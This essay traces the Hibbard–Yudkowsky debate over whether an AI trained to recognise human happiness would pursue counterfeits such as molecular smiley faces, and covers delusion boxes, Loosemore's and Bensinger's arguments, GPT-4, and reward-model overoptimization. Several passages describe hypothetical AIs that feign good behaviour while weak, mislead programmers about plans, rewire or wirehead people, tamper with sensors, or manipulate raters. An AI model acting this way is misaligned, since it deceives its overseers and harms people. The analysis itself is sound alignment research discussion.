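Yudkowsky replied on 12 June that he was talking about friendliness. He also gave his clearest argument, which depends on the difference between *discriminating* and *classifying*. Discriminating between two pictures means noticing that they differ. Any computer can do this by comparing the pixels, and a superintelligence would certainly notice that a molecular smiley face isn't a human face. Classifying them means deciding which pictures belong together, and the pictures alone don't determine that, since no photo contains a label marking it as a good example for the network.

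He asked Hibbard to imagine an AI that has learned from fifteen labelled items and later meets eighteen new ones. In the table, the names of the two rules are added for clarity, but the items are his:

| | Label in training | "Smiling human face" | "Anything shaped like a smile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 human smiles | yes | yes | yes |
| 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars | no | no | no |
| 2 new human smiles | none | yes | yes |
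| 3 molecular smiley faces | none | no | yes |
| 13 new animals, boats, galaxies and nanofactories | none | no | no |

Both rules fit the training examples, and so do many others. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to divide eighteen new items into "yes" and "no", and the fifteen labels alone don't exclude any of them. The AI will arrive at the division the programmers want only if it already tends to prefer the same rules they do.

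Yudkowsky also imagined the reverse of the tank story, in which the Army wanted to detect cloudy weather but the same 200 photos, with the same labels, produced a network that detected tanks. The officers would have been just as annoyed, and somebody would have said that a really intelligent machine could surely tell a cloudy day from a sunny one.

Hibbard answered on 15 June that people agree about most classifications, which is how they understand one another. For example, nearly everyone would say that a molecular smiley face isn't a human being. Because he believed that human brains work by reinforcement learning, he concluded that a superintelligence that worked the same way would classify things within the same broad consensus.

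This doesn't follow. People may agree because they have similar brains and upbringings, and learning from rewards wouldn't by itself give an AI either one. Yudkowsky's chapter made this point at length, describing humans as a tiny circle on a map of all possible minds and warning that two AIs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had already used the tank story to make much the same argument in 1992. They concluded that a network would need the size, structure and socialization of a human brain to share people's sense of which generalizations are appropriate.

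Hibbard also objected that reinforcement learning is a kind of problem rather than an algorithm, and he included evolution and the scientific method among the examples. He thought nobody could refute an idea this broad by showing that one sort of network fails. He was right about that, but the breadth also weakens his own case. A category that includes evolution guarantees very little about the result, since evolution rewarded reproduction and produced people who use contraception.

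### Speakers that chirp "Good job!"

Hibbard's 2004 design was supposed to handle disagreements about classification by rewarding the recognizer when people agreed with it. Yudkowsky argued in the letter of 12 June that this only moves the problem. Instead of recognizing that a molecular smiley face is a bad example of happiness, the AI has to recognize that "tiny molecular speakers" chirping "Yes! Good job!" are a bad example of human agreement. The programmers can't settle this by asking people whether the speakers count, because the AI would first have to recognize the answer as coming from people.

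Hibbard's best reply was that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. This is true almost by definition if the reward really is for agreement. But a program can reward only what it can detect, such as the sounds or gestures of whatever it currently recognises as human. So the designer has to make sure that this signal keeps tracking agreement even when the AI could produce it more easily in some other way.

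Yudkowsky considered reinforcement learning the wrong approach altogether, and compared Hibbard's six conditions for a fair test to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

Both men made some concessions. Hibbard accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than his own "recognize as accurately as any human". He said he would intervene if anybody tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. He preferred his newer ideas but called them only "more likely" to be safe, because he didn't believe anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly forever. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any positive proposal in CFAI that he would still call correct, except perhaps the calculation of the value of information, which was standard anyway. He thought some of CFAI's criticisms of other designs still held.

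### Drama over reason

Hibbard (2006) then gave his side in *Reply to AIRisk*, a public web page that linked to most of the letters. He repeated that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with a particular kind of network, and added that even this kind could learn to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He pointed out that existing systems could already identify particular people in surveillance video. He accused Yudkowsky of assuming that an AI would be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to recognise a face. He considered this an obvious contradiction that showed a "preference for drama over reason".

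The same page contains the best answer to this accusation. Hibbard described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, and noted that Yudkowsky separated them too. In Hibbard's design, the happiness recognizer is part of the motives and the ability to control a galaxy is part of the means, so the two can differ in quality without contradiction. A machine might have an excellent model of physics and human psychology and still be motivated by a recognizer that its programmers trained years earlier on a few thousand faces.

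The accusation is stronger if the recognizer improves along with the rest of the machine, as Hibbard wanted in 2004. A scenario in which the recognizer stays at the level of a 2006 neural network while everything else becomes superhuman would then need explaining. Yudkowsky's argument about classification still applies, though, because a more intelligent recognizer would be better at telling things apart but wouldn't necessarily sort them as people want.

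Yudkowsky thanked Hibbard in the draft of 31 August and added the footnote he had promised, in which he referred readers to Hibbard's page and said that Hibbard had replaced the 2001 proposal with the two-layer system. He kept the 2001 quotation in the chapter because he found no paragraph in the later papers that would make as much sense to a newcomer.

### "Magical Categories"

Two years later, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, returned to Hibbard's sentence about discriminations that are "trivial to current humans". He now tried to show how little a set of examples settles. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, each of which can be black or white, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. A concept such as "smile" divides these images into examples and non-examples. Each image can fall on either side, which makes the number of possible concepts

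2^(2⁶⁵⁵³⁶)

Each labelled image excludes half of the remaining concepts. A hundred labels therefore divide the total by 2¹⁰⁰, which makes almost no difference to a number this large. If the AI had no preference among concepts, it would need a label for every possible image. In practice, every learning program has such preferences, which researchers call its *inductive bias*, and they mostly determine which concept it learns.

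The calculation shows that learning from examples requires some bias, but not that an AI's bias will be a bad one. Most of the concepts it counts are random divisions that no person or learning program would ever choose. The dispute is about the few simple concepts that remain, such as "smiling human face" and "anything shaped like a smile", and counting can't determine which of these a program will learn.

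Yudkowsky also asked why a molecular smiley face seems so obviously not to be a smile. He suggested that Hibbard knew it wasn't one because he knew he didn't want an AI to make such faces. A person sorting paintings would say that the *Mona Lisa* is smiling, although she is only paint. On this account, what people count as a smile depends on their purpose, and training photos don't contain that purpose.

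New technology can also raise questions that the examples don't cover. Yudkowsky mentioned Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over her life support. Suppose an AI had learned the difference between living and dead people from pictures of ancient Greece. No one in those pictures was on life support, so the people who labelled them never had to decide whether switching it off would be murder, and the AI couldn't learn the answer from their labels.

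Yudkowsky blamed two errors for Hibbard's confidence. People underestimate how complicated their concepts are because they don't notice the values that shape them. They also search for ideas that they would approve of, so it seems to them that no intelligent being would choose a classification that serves their purposes badly. Yudkowsky used the term *magical category* for a simple word, such as "good" or "happy", that an AI designer expects to be enough to specify an AI's goal.

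He asked sarcastically why nobody made a chess player by training a network on won and lost games. Some of the strongest chess programs now use networks trained this way, along with a search through possible moves, which weakens his comparison. But chess is better suited to this kind of training than happiness is, because the rules determine who has won and the program can't improve its score by persuading someone to call a lost game a win.

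Yudkowsky then supposed that Hibbard had succeeded, and that the AI's concept covered exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. He thought the result would still be a disaster. The AI would behave well while it was weak, then later remove people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and start copying them. He imagined a similar end for the 2004 design, with the AI mass-producing something it classes as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

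He called the underlying problem solvable but "unpatchable". He wrote that it would take a deep solution that was neither learning from labelled examples nor writing definitions by hand, but the post doesn't describe one.

### Three questions in one picture

The perfect smile concept is a different kind of failure from the tank classifier. The Army's network sorts ordinary photos wrongly, while this AI sorts every expression correctly and still does something terrible. The smiley faces had stood for both failures since 2006, and much of the quarrel came from treating three questions as one:

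- Does the recognizer classify ordinary cases correctly?
- What scores highest when a powerful machine searches through every case it could create?
- Does the machine have any motive to close the gap between a high score and what people wanted?

Hibbard was mostly right about ordinary cases. A recognizer that could tell people from drawings was well within reach, and Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell them apart. Better training data, including pictures of smiley faces, improves classification further. The tank story is only about classification, which is one reason it is a poor introduction to the rest of the argument.

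Suppose, then, that the recognizer is excellent. The following figures are invented. A machine has 70 kg of matter and wants the highest total score. It can make one smiling person, whom the recognizer scores at 0.99 out of 1, or it can make molecular pictures that weigh 10⁻²⁰ kg each. The matter is enough for

70 ÷ 10⁻²⁰ = 7 × 10²¹ pictures

and the machine's choice depends on how the recognizer scores them:

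| Score for each picture | All the pictures together | One smiling person | What the machine makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 (10⁻⁶) | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 0.99 | pictures |
| 10⁻²² | 0.7 | 0.99 | a person |
| exactly 0 | 0 | 0.99 | a person |
| any score, but only living people count | 0 | 0.99 | a person |

If we read the scores as degrees of confidence, the recognizer in the top row assigns a 99.9999% probability that a picture isn't a smiling person. That is a correct classification by any ordinary standard, yet the machine still makes pictures, because each one takes so few resources that even a millionth of a point is worth having. Hibbard could therefore be right that the recognizer can tell pictures from smiling people, and Yudkowsky could still be right that the machine would fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

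The other rows show that this outcome isn't inevitable. The pictures lose if each scores less than about 1.4 × 10⁻²², including when the rule gives them zero. But under any of these rules, the machine still benefits from finding a counterfeit that scores highly.

A powerful search is more likely to find such counterfeits. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the recognizer gives a perfect score to one lifeless design in a trillion (10¹²). Testers who try a million designs have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding a counterfeit, so they will almost certainly report that the recognizer works. A machine that searches a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) designs will find about a thousand. The machine also selects the designs that score best, which include the recognizer's rare mistakes, whereas the testers took a fair sample.

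Counting only living people is the strongest of these protections, but it depends on the machine recognising living people correctly, and a search could find mistakes there too. It also doesn't protect the people who do count. If an ordinary smile scores 0.99 and a face wired into a permanent smile scores 1.00, the machine gains 0.01 for every person it operates on, without misclassifying anything.

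Whether the machine has a motive to close the gap depends on its design. A machine with the frozen recognizer of 2001 has none, however well it understands what its makers wanted. In Hibbard's later machine, the reward for agreement gives the recognizing part a motive, as long as the agreement is real. External reference semantics would give the whole AI a motive, because the recognizer's output would be only evidence about happiness.

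Without such a motive, a machine that understands the gap has a reason to hide it. One reader of *Magical Categories* noticed that the smiles a young AI gets by pleasing its programmers are few compared with the number it could make later, so it would behave well mostly to keep them from interfering. It might avoid producing smiles in ways that looked disturbing and tell the programmers that it had come to understand the morality behind their lessons.

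## Whether a capable AI would correct the mistake

After 2008, the dispute centered on why an AI capable of taking over a galaxy wouldn't recognize its programmers' mistake and correct it, a question Hibbard had raised in 2006. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would recognize the mistake but have no reason to correct it. Hibbard went back to work on his design, and other people took up his side of the argument.

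### A million labelled faces

Yudkowsky restated his case in a 2011 conference paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. Richard Loosemore quotes its main passages in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* to attack them. In place of the Army's 200 photos, Yudkowsky imagined a million cases labelled as happiness or not happiness. If no molecular smiley face appears among them, he argued, the simplest boundary around the happy cases may still include some smiley face the AI could build. Even if the programmers somehow excluded every such picture and every tiny doll, he argued, the AI would still turn all the matter it could reach into smiling human faces.

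He blamed the disagreement on a belief he had met even among competent programmers, that an AI is a "ghost-in-the-machine" that reads through its code as a set of instructions and declines to follow any that would turn out badly. He agreed that an AI should check its plans with its programmers. But if the AI's preference is for the programmers to be satisfied with its code, rewiring their brains might satisfy them more than any change to the code could, which is the bargain from the second dialogue of 2001.

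Yudkowsky also wrote that, as far as he knew, Hibbard had not abandoned his proposal. Hibbard had already repudiated the hard-wired recognizer in 2006, but he still wanted machines to learn their values from people's happiness.

In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) drew on the philosopher David Hume's observation that writers slide from how the world is to how it ought to be without explaining the step. The essay answered the website Edge's annual question, which that year was about machines that think. In modern terms, an agent's preferences contain information that its beliefs don't. If a mind prefers a universe of happy, varied civilizations to a universe of paperclips, reversing that one preference gives another possible mind that knows all the same facts.

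He then retold the smiley-face story with more attention to its early stages. The AI learns from examples of happy people and goes around making people smile, and the programmers take this as experimental support for their method. Later it invents molecular nanotechnology. The early success misleads the programmers because an AI that values only smile shapes would have behaved just like one that values happiness.

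Hume's point shows that a brilliant mind can have a terrible goal, but not how often a particular kind of training would produce one. The two AIs also behave alike only while neither can produce counterfeit smiles. If a weak AI can already fake a few, for instance by tampering with its camera, its programmers may find out early.

### Valuing the world instead of the senses

Tampering with the camera was the problem Hibbard worked on next. In 2011 the researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a *delusion box*, an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. If the agent's reward arrives through its observations, it can set the box to report the maximum reward of 1 for ever. Let P be its confidence that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most

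rP + (1 − P)

so the agent is sure to use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If honest work pays 0.8, that happens at 83%, and the agent can raise its confidence as high as it likes by exploring.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that the agent should work out how good things are in two steps. First it infers a model of the world from h, the history of everything it has done and observed. It chooses the program q that maximises

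P(h | q) · ρ(q)

where P(h | q) is the chance that q would produce that history and ρ(q) is a prior probability that favours short programs. Then it values the states of the world that the model describes, including ones it can't observe:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

Here z stands for one possible history of the model's hidden states. The observations are now only evidence about the thing the agent values.

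Hibbard took the idea from his own feelings about his dogs. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and since he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. He judged that they were reasonably happy. He based these judgments on his picture of the world, and he had a motive to avoid any delusion that would make that picture less accurate.

In one of his examples, the world contains a variable that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts the next value. If it watches the variable, it will be right on three steps out of four and have an even chance on the other, averaging 0.875 points per step. If it switches on a delusion box, it can make its sensor report anything, but the points still depend on the variable itself. The agent would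 then have to guess the variable's value, and its average would fall to 0.5. It can foresee this, so it does not switch the box on.

Yudkowsky had given much the same reply to wireheading in 2001. Hibbard put the idea into mathematics that other researchers could check. He acknowledged that he had two examples but no proof for a broad class of agents. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would have no further reason to keep observing.

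The larger difficulty is that the designers have to specify what the agent values before it has learned a model. Hibbard suggested that they could supply descriptions, images or recordings, which the agent would later match to something in the model. He gave people's health, wealth and happiness as examples, and assumed that suitable matching algorithms would exist. If a description matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps looking. He didn't discuss what happens if it matches the wrong thing, which is the case that matters for the smiley faces:

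| What the machine does | Value comes from its observations | Value comes from its model of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds its own cameras pictures of happy people | pays | doesn't pay |
| Fills the galaxy with molecular smiley faces | pays if the recognizer accepts them | pays if the description of a happy person matches them |
| Wires living people into permanent smiles | pays if the recognizer accepts them | pays if the description of happiness matches them |

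The new design removes the incentive in the first row. In the other two rows, the machine's model of what it has built is accurate, and the error is in the description.

Hibbard also proved that such an agent will never choose to change its utility function. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, and that nothing outside can read or alter its program. He offered this as reassurance that an agent which avoids the delusion box won't rewrite itself to use it. But the proof covers bad utility functions as well as good ones, so an agent with a faulty description of happiness would keep that description. Yudkowsky had called this behaviour "too stable".

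### How far Hibbard moved

From April to July 2012, Hibbard discussed the dispute in public letters with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute. Hibbard agreed that ordinary reinforcement learning, with external rewards, has serious problems, and said he did not advocate a naive neural network. He still thought that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed, but answered that being able to learn human values doesn't imply being motivated to do so. He thought that getting the first superintelligence to learn human values and act on them would be like getting the first atomic bomb to explode in the shape of an elephant.

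Hibbard then tried an argument that didn't depend on getting every value right. He argued that reasonable people give human extinction the lowest possible value, so an AI whose utility function comes from people's values by any adequate method should do the same, and won't dismantle people for their atoms. Muehlhauser replied that most people believe in fates worse than death, and that many would prefer extinction to the way things are now, at least if it came without much suffering. He also pointed out that the AI would still need to know what counts as a human. Only this last point seriously damages the argument. Extinction can rank very low without ranking last, and the people who prefer it needn't change the overall ranking if most others disagree. But an AI that misidentifies humans can exterminate them without recording any loss. Over the course of the letters, Hibbard narrowed his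 claim from a "broad range" of methods to a range of adequate ones.

He admitted he had no proof of a solution. He thought he and Muehlhauser simply had different intuitions about where the danger lay, and he still worried more about an AI that knew human values perfectly well but served a rich minority.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) gathered his remedies for several kinds of unintended behaviour. He wanted the AI to learn human values statistically, because he thought people couldn't describe them adequately in rules. He also described the danger of "corrupting the reward generator", in which the AI changes the people whose values it is supposed to satisfy. To prevent this, he proposed a utility function that judges the world at one time by the values of people at another.

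Using the ratings of people today answers the objection about pleasure centres that Robin Lee Powell had raised in 2006. Suppose people with permanently stimulated brains would rate their lives at 10, while people today would rate such a life at 1 and an ordinary good life at 6. An AI that uses the future people's ratings will operate on everybody, but one that uses today's ratings won't. However, it will also judge the future by today's prejudices. Hibbard wanted AIs to adapt as humanity's values changed, so they would need some way to tell whether they had caused a change themselves. Yudkowsky had met the same problem in causal validity semantics.

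Hibbard conceded a good deal. He no longer relied on a reward that the machine could counterfeit, and he took seriously the idea that a powerful AI would tamper with whatever measured its success. He didn't present this as a concession to Yudkowsky. The 2011 paper credits the problem to Ring, Orseau and Daniel Dewey, and doesn't mention smiley faces. In the November 2015 edition of his book, however, Hibbard listed an affiliation with Yudkowsky's institute and credited Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of warnings about machines that follow simple instructions to harmful extremes.

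### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

Loosemore, another AI researcher, thought the disaster stories described a machine that couldn't exist. His main example was an AI that is supposed to make people happy and decides to force everyone onto a dopamine drip. He asked why anyone should call a machine superintelligent for proposing something that most people would take as a sign of insanity in a person.

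Loosemore traced the stories to an assumption he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which an AI treats its own conclusions as beyond question. A superintelligent AI would know that its reasoning is fallible, because many of its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it often has to cut a search short, yet it would act as if it were infallible. Loosemore thought this contradiction would cripple the AI long before it became dangerous, unless the AI noticed the contradiction and redesigned itself. He also asked why a machine that ignored such a glaring error about dopamine wouldn't have ignored glaring errors all along, which would have prevented it from becoming superintelligent.

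A reader distinguished between B001, which the programmers have written code to maximise, and B002, which is what they mean by benevolence. Even if the AI came to understand this difference perfectly, the reader argued, it would still use its intelligence to maximise B001, because that is what it does, and switching to B002 would produce less B001. Loosemore replied that this only repeated the view he said he had already refuted.

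The two sides were talking about different errors, and a calculation shows where each is right. Suppose the AI is 95% sure that the dopamine plan will achieve its goal, and its programmers then object in horror.

- If the goal is *to do what the programmers meant*, their objection is strong evidence. Say that they would object to 90% of plans that miss their meaning and to 1% of plans that fit it. The AI's confidence falls from 95% to about 17%. An AI that went ahead anyway would be reasoning badly, as Loosemore said.
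- If the goal is *a high reading on a happiness recognizer*, the programmers would object to the drip whether or not it raised the reading. Their objection is no evidence about the reading, and the AI's confidence stays at 95%.

The second AI can be as humble about its reasoning as Loosemore wants. It can double-check its chemistry, its predictions and its estimate of how people will resist. None of this leads it to doubt its goal, because it didn't reach the goal by reasoning. This also explains how it could have become superintelligent, since it would have corrected every error that kept it from a high reading.

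Loosemore also proposed that designers add "checking code" to compare the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. He found it absurd that Yudkowsky's AI would rewire its programmers to get their approval, since it should have asked them about the rewiring first. He thought Yudkowsky had tacitly given the AI a rule that efficiency outranks everything else, and that designers could easily give efficiency a lower priority.

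In Yudkowsky's example, the AI was maximising the programmers' satisfaction and chose surgery because surgery produced more satisfaction, not because of a separate rule about efficiency. But Loosemore's remedy works on this example if the designers make approval a condition instead of a quantity to maximise. The AI then can't begin any part of a plan until the programmers agree, so it has to describe the surgery to them while their brains are still intact, and they will refuse. The remaining difficulty is that an AI whose goal still favours surgery has a reason to mislead them, for example by calling it a treatment for headaches.

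In the long run, Loosemore wanted a different kind of AI, which he called *swarm relaxation*. Many simple elements would adjust to one another until they satisfied as many weak constraints as possible, much as he believed human brains do. No single statement would define the system's goal. He pointed out that about seven billion intelligences of this sort already existed, while there were none of the logical sort his opponents described. When readers pressed him, he said that such a system could go badly wrong only if thousands of constraints failed independently at the same time.

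If 1,000 constraints each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that half of them are wrong at once is less than one in 10²⁰⁰. But if the AI learned them all from the same people, or from the same flawed set of labels, a single cause could make most of them wrong, and the chance might be nearer to 10%.

### The genie that knows and doesn't care

Rob Bensinger, who worked for Yudkowsky's institute, had answered a shorter version of Loosemore's argument in 2013. In that version, Loosemore said that a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would be too confused about everything else to be a threat. Bensinger replied that a superintelligent genie would understand a wish better than the person who made it, but might not care what the person meant.

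He thought people forgot that programmers write a seed AI, not a superintelligence. The seed may be too simple to understand an instruction to be Friendly, yet how they write it determines the goals of all later versions. The superintelligence could explain how they should have written the seed, but only after they had written it.

Bensinger argued that even an instruction to become Friendly later has to be written in code. Programmers could tell the seed to drop its first values and become Friendly once it is clever enough to know what that means, but they would have to supply the criteria for it to follow. If those criteria were slightly off, the AI would follow them and end up with the wrong values. If the programmers could write criteria that made an AI care about their true intentions, they would already have solved the problem the instruction was supposed to avoid.

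Bensinger expected AI to become intelligent before anyone worked out how to give it the right values, partly because many more people were working on intelligence and partly because intelligence is useful for almost any goal. He also thought intelligence was easier to improve by trial and error. An AI that predicts badly soon sees its predictions fail, but nothing in the world corrects an AI that has the wrong values.

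In a comment, Yudkowsky described nearly the same scenario as the smiley faces, with a reward button in place of the recognizer. In this version, the AI has a motive to claim that the button has made it moral until it is powerful enough to turn all available matter into reward-button circuitry.

Humans show that a mind can understand the process that made it without adopting that process's "aims". People know why natural selection favoured sex, and they use contraception anyway. Bensinger's argument succeeds against the claim that understanding an intention automatically makes it a goal.

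The further conclusion that programmers can't make use of the AI's understanding depends on the assumption that this understanding arrives only after the AI's goals are fixed. If programmers have a machine that understands what they mean while they can still change its goals, they can consult it as they write those goals, or build its understanding into them. Hibbard had assumed in his letters to Muehlhauser that the understanding would come first. People would build intelligent machines, then use them to learn human values, and only then derive a utility function from the result.

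### Whether Yudkowsky attacked a strawman

The same confusion over timing ran through a long dispute about Hibbard in the comments on *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), which lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence. One commenter called the smiley faces a superficial strawman, arguing that Hibbard had proposed to teach a machine about happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that Yudkowsky had answered as if the machine would learn to value smiles.

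A defender of Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence would know what people wanted and wouldn't care. The critic said that this missed the point, because "learning human values" can mean two things. An AI may learn accurately what people value as part of its general knowledge, which wouldn't make it care about those values. Or its builders may train a component to recognise what people value and use that component as the AI's goal. Hibbard had proposed the second, but the defender was answering people who rely on the first.

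A third participant quoted *Magical Categories*, where Yudkowsky had written that the real problem of Friendly AI is "one of communication", since no training data can fully convey a category such as "good". On that account, the AI doesn't care about goodness because nobody could fully convey to it what goodness is. If training data can convey much more than Yudkowsky expected in 2008, one of his reasons for expecting danger is weaker, though the danger may remain. The defender agreed that the emphasis might have shifted between 2008 and 2013, and that Yudkowsky, like most people, had been surprised by how well recent AIs learn fuzzy human concepts.

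He still expected Hibbard's plan to fail, for reasons that don't involve smiley faces. A recognizer learns from labels that people supply, and people make predictable mistakes. It will make fewer errors on those labels if it learns "looks happy to the people labelling" than if it learns "happy". An AI with that goal would become very good at fooling people. He also thought that nobody knew how to turn a recognizer into the goal of a general AI. The critic thought this part was straightforward, because a recognizer and a utility function both turn a description of the world into a number, but he wasn't optimistic about Hibbard's 2001 plan either.

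The charge is fair as a criticism of Yudkowsky's illustration. He reduced three kinds of evidence to one and happiness to a facial expression, which made the plan sound sillier than it was. His argument still holds, since a machine that can make fake faces can presumably make fake voices and gestures too. The critic's distinction is the more valuable part of the exchange, because it explains why both sides felt that nobody was answering them.

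An old comment by Yudkowsky, which the defender quoted, partly supports each side. Yudkowsky wrote that an unFriendly AI would model human moral reasoning very accurately in order to manipulate people. But he thought it would never consider what people would want if they knew all the facts, because nobody in its world acts on that. He added that the step from a model of how people reason to a description of what is right might be fairly short, and that programmers might be able to take it themselves.

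### What GPT-4 changed

Language models are neural networks, the family of programs that Loosemore considered closest to his swarm design. By 2023, they could discuss right and wrong in ordinary English. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this ability should change some minds at Yudkowsky's institute. He explicitly said he wasn't claiming that anyone there had thought AIs would fail to understand human values.

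Barnett divided the older problem into two tasks: producing a function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can, and making an AI care about maximising it. He held that the institute's writers had described both as hard. GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that year, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett concluded that the first task was turning out to be easier than the writers had suggested, and left the second open.

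He distinguished this from mere understanding by whether people can access it. An AI that privately understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, so its knowledge is no use to anyone trying to write a goal. GPT-4 gives its judgments when asked, and programmers could in principle use a later model's judgments as the function they had been missing.

Barnett supported his history with statements from the institute itself. In 2017 Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had told the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom that floods a room because it was ordered to fill a cauldron, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett also read Bensinger's essay as a warning that the genie cares too much about the goal it was given, which makes writing that goal part of the difficulty. This reading is right, because Bensinger's genie ignores what its makers meant out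 of devotion to the goal they wrote.

The institute's side had said that the argument was always about getting an AI to care. Soares wrote that most of the problem lay in pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, and much less in choosing where to point it. Yudkowsky argued similarly in his May 2024 note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Bensinger conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would handle language so well so early, before it could match people at science in general. Barnett suspected that this explained the older pessimism. In 2010 Yudkowsky had applauded someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Anyone who believed that would expect a machine that understood English to arrive too late to help.

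On this point Barnett is persuasive. Machines now understand much of what people mean while programmers can still retrain them, which Bensinger's essay had ruled out. It doesn't follow that the machines' judgements are good enough to maximise. One reader objected that the more powerfully a machine pursues a goal, the more exactly somebody has to specify it. Barnett answered that *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* requires only the judgements an ordinary person would make, and that a higher standard would be a new demand.

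Soares had put the objection in terms of faces. He granted that AIs can work out what a face is, but said that if you ask one for the most face-like thing possible, the result doesn't look very human. Somebody replied that users can already make this kind of request by asking an image generator for its most probable image. But the most probable face is close to a typical one, while the image that scores highest on a face detector may resemble nothing in the training data. A machine that aims for outcomes people would find typically good can therefore work with a much less accurate concept of goodness than one that looks for the highest possible score.

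GPT-4 also judges descriptions of outcomes rather than the outcomes themselves. If another AI wrote the descriptions and tried to maximise GPT-4's approval, it could write more flattering descriptions without improving the outcomes. This is the same failure as the delusion box, except that the AI manipulates English text instead of sensor input. Hibbard's remedy would be to apply the judgement to the AI's own model of the world, so that flattering descriptions would not help it. The designers would then have to make a judge trained on text work with whatever form that model takes.

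Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) published a reply in November to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares made their case again. They complained that people who fear AI have no standard argument for critics to answer, and chose the book because it came closest to one.

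## What language models trained on human approval show

The way developers train language models is much like Hibbard's 2004 design, so it bears more directly on his plan than Barnett's argument from GPT-4 about what a language model understands. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

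Developers usually assume that the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer the first answer:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these percentages fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

| | Hibbard's 2004 design | Training on human feedback |
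|---|---|---|
| What people supply | agreement about who is human and who is happy | judgments of which answer is better |
| What the first part learns | to recognise people and their happiness | to predict which answer people prefer |
| What earns the second part a reward | happiness, as the first part recognises it | a high score from the first part |
| When the first part changes | continually | when developers retrain it |
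| What the second part can change | the world | mainly the text of its replies |

Approval of an answer is much narrower than happiness. A rater judges the answer and usually doesn't learn whether it helped the user, whereas Hibbard wanted his machine to count people's satisfaction with life over many years. Failures of approval training therefore don't refute that part of his plan. Developers also mix approval with other rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a failed update to ChatGPT, lists rewards for correctness, helpfulness and safety alongside whether users like the answer.

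The last row of the table matters most for the smiley faces, because Yudkowsky's scenario depends on a system able to remake its surroundings, and none of the experiments on approval below tests such a system. The experiments can test earlier steps in each man's argument, such as whether a recognizer stays accurate when a machine searches for high scores.

### Telling happiness from a smile

Both men thought a sufficiently advanced machine could tell a face from a drawing of one. Telling whether a smiling person is happy is harder. *Coupling deep and handcrafted features to assess smile genuineness* (2025) points out that people can pose a smile, and that even a spontaneous one may come from sadness, fear or embarrassment. Programs do better with video than with still images because the way a smile develops helps show whether it is posed.

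The labels are also a problem. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) reports that there is no consistent method for telling posed emotions from spontaneous ones, and uses a rule only for smiles, which researchers have studied most. The rule counts a smile with raised cheeks, curled lips and parted lips as genuine, and one without the raised cheeks as posed. It may sort ordinary photos quite well, but a machine rewarded by this rule would only need to get people to raise their cheeks when they smile.

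Facial expressions carry useful information. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an experiment by Broekens in which a robot learned significantly faster when people's expressions served as its reward. The study collected expressions and key presses from 498 people and built a model that predicts a trainer's feedback from her face. The model resembles Hibbard's recognizer on a small scale, but it learns to predict which key she will press rather than how she feels.

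Language models can judge from more information than a facial expression, but they still miss some harms. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to judge whether a chatbot's replies were harmful. The model could spot a chatbot that encouraged drug abuse or endorsed extreme political views. It was much less reliable with subtler harm, such as a chatbot that talked a customer out of booking because its booking tool had failed.

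Hibbard was therefore right about obvious cases, as he had been about telling people from drawings. Mistakes occur when the outward signs don't match what they are supposed to indicate, and a search for high scores would favor those cases.

### Pushing hard on a learned score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a language model is optimised for high scores. Because human judgments are expensive, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised a language model against the proxies.

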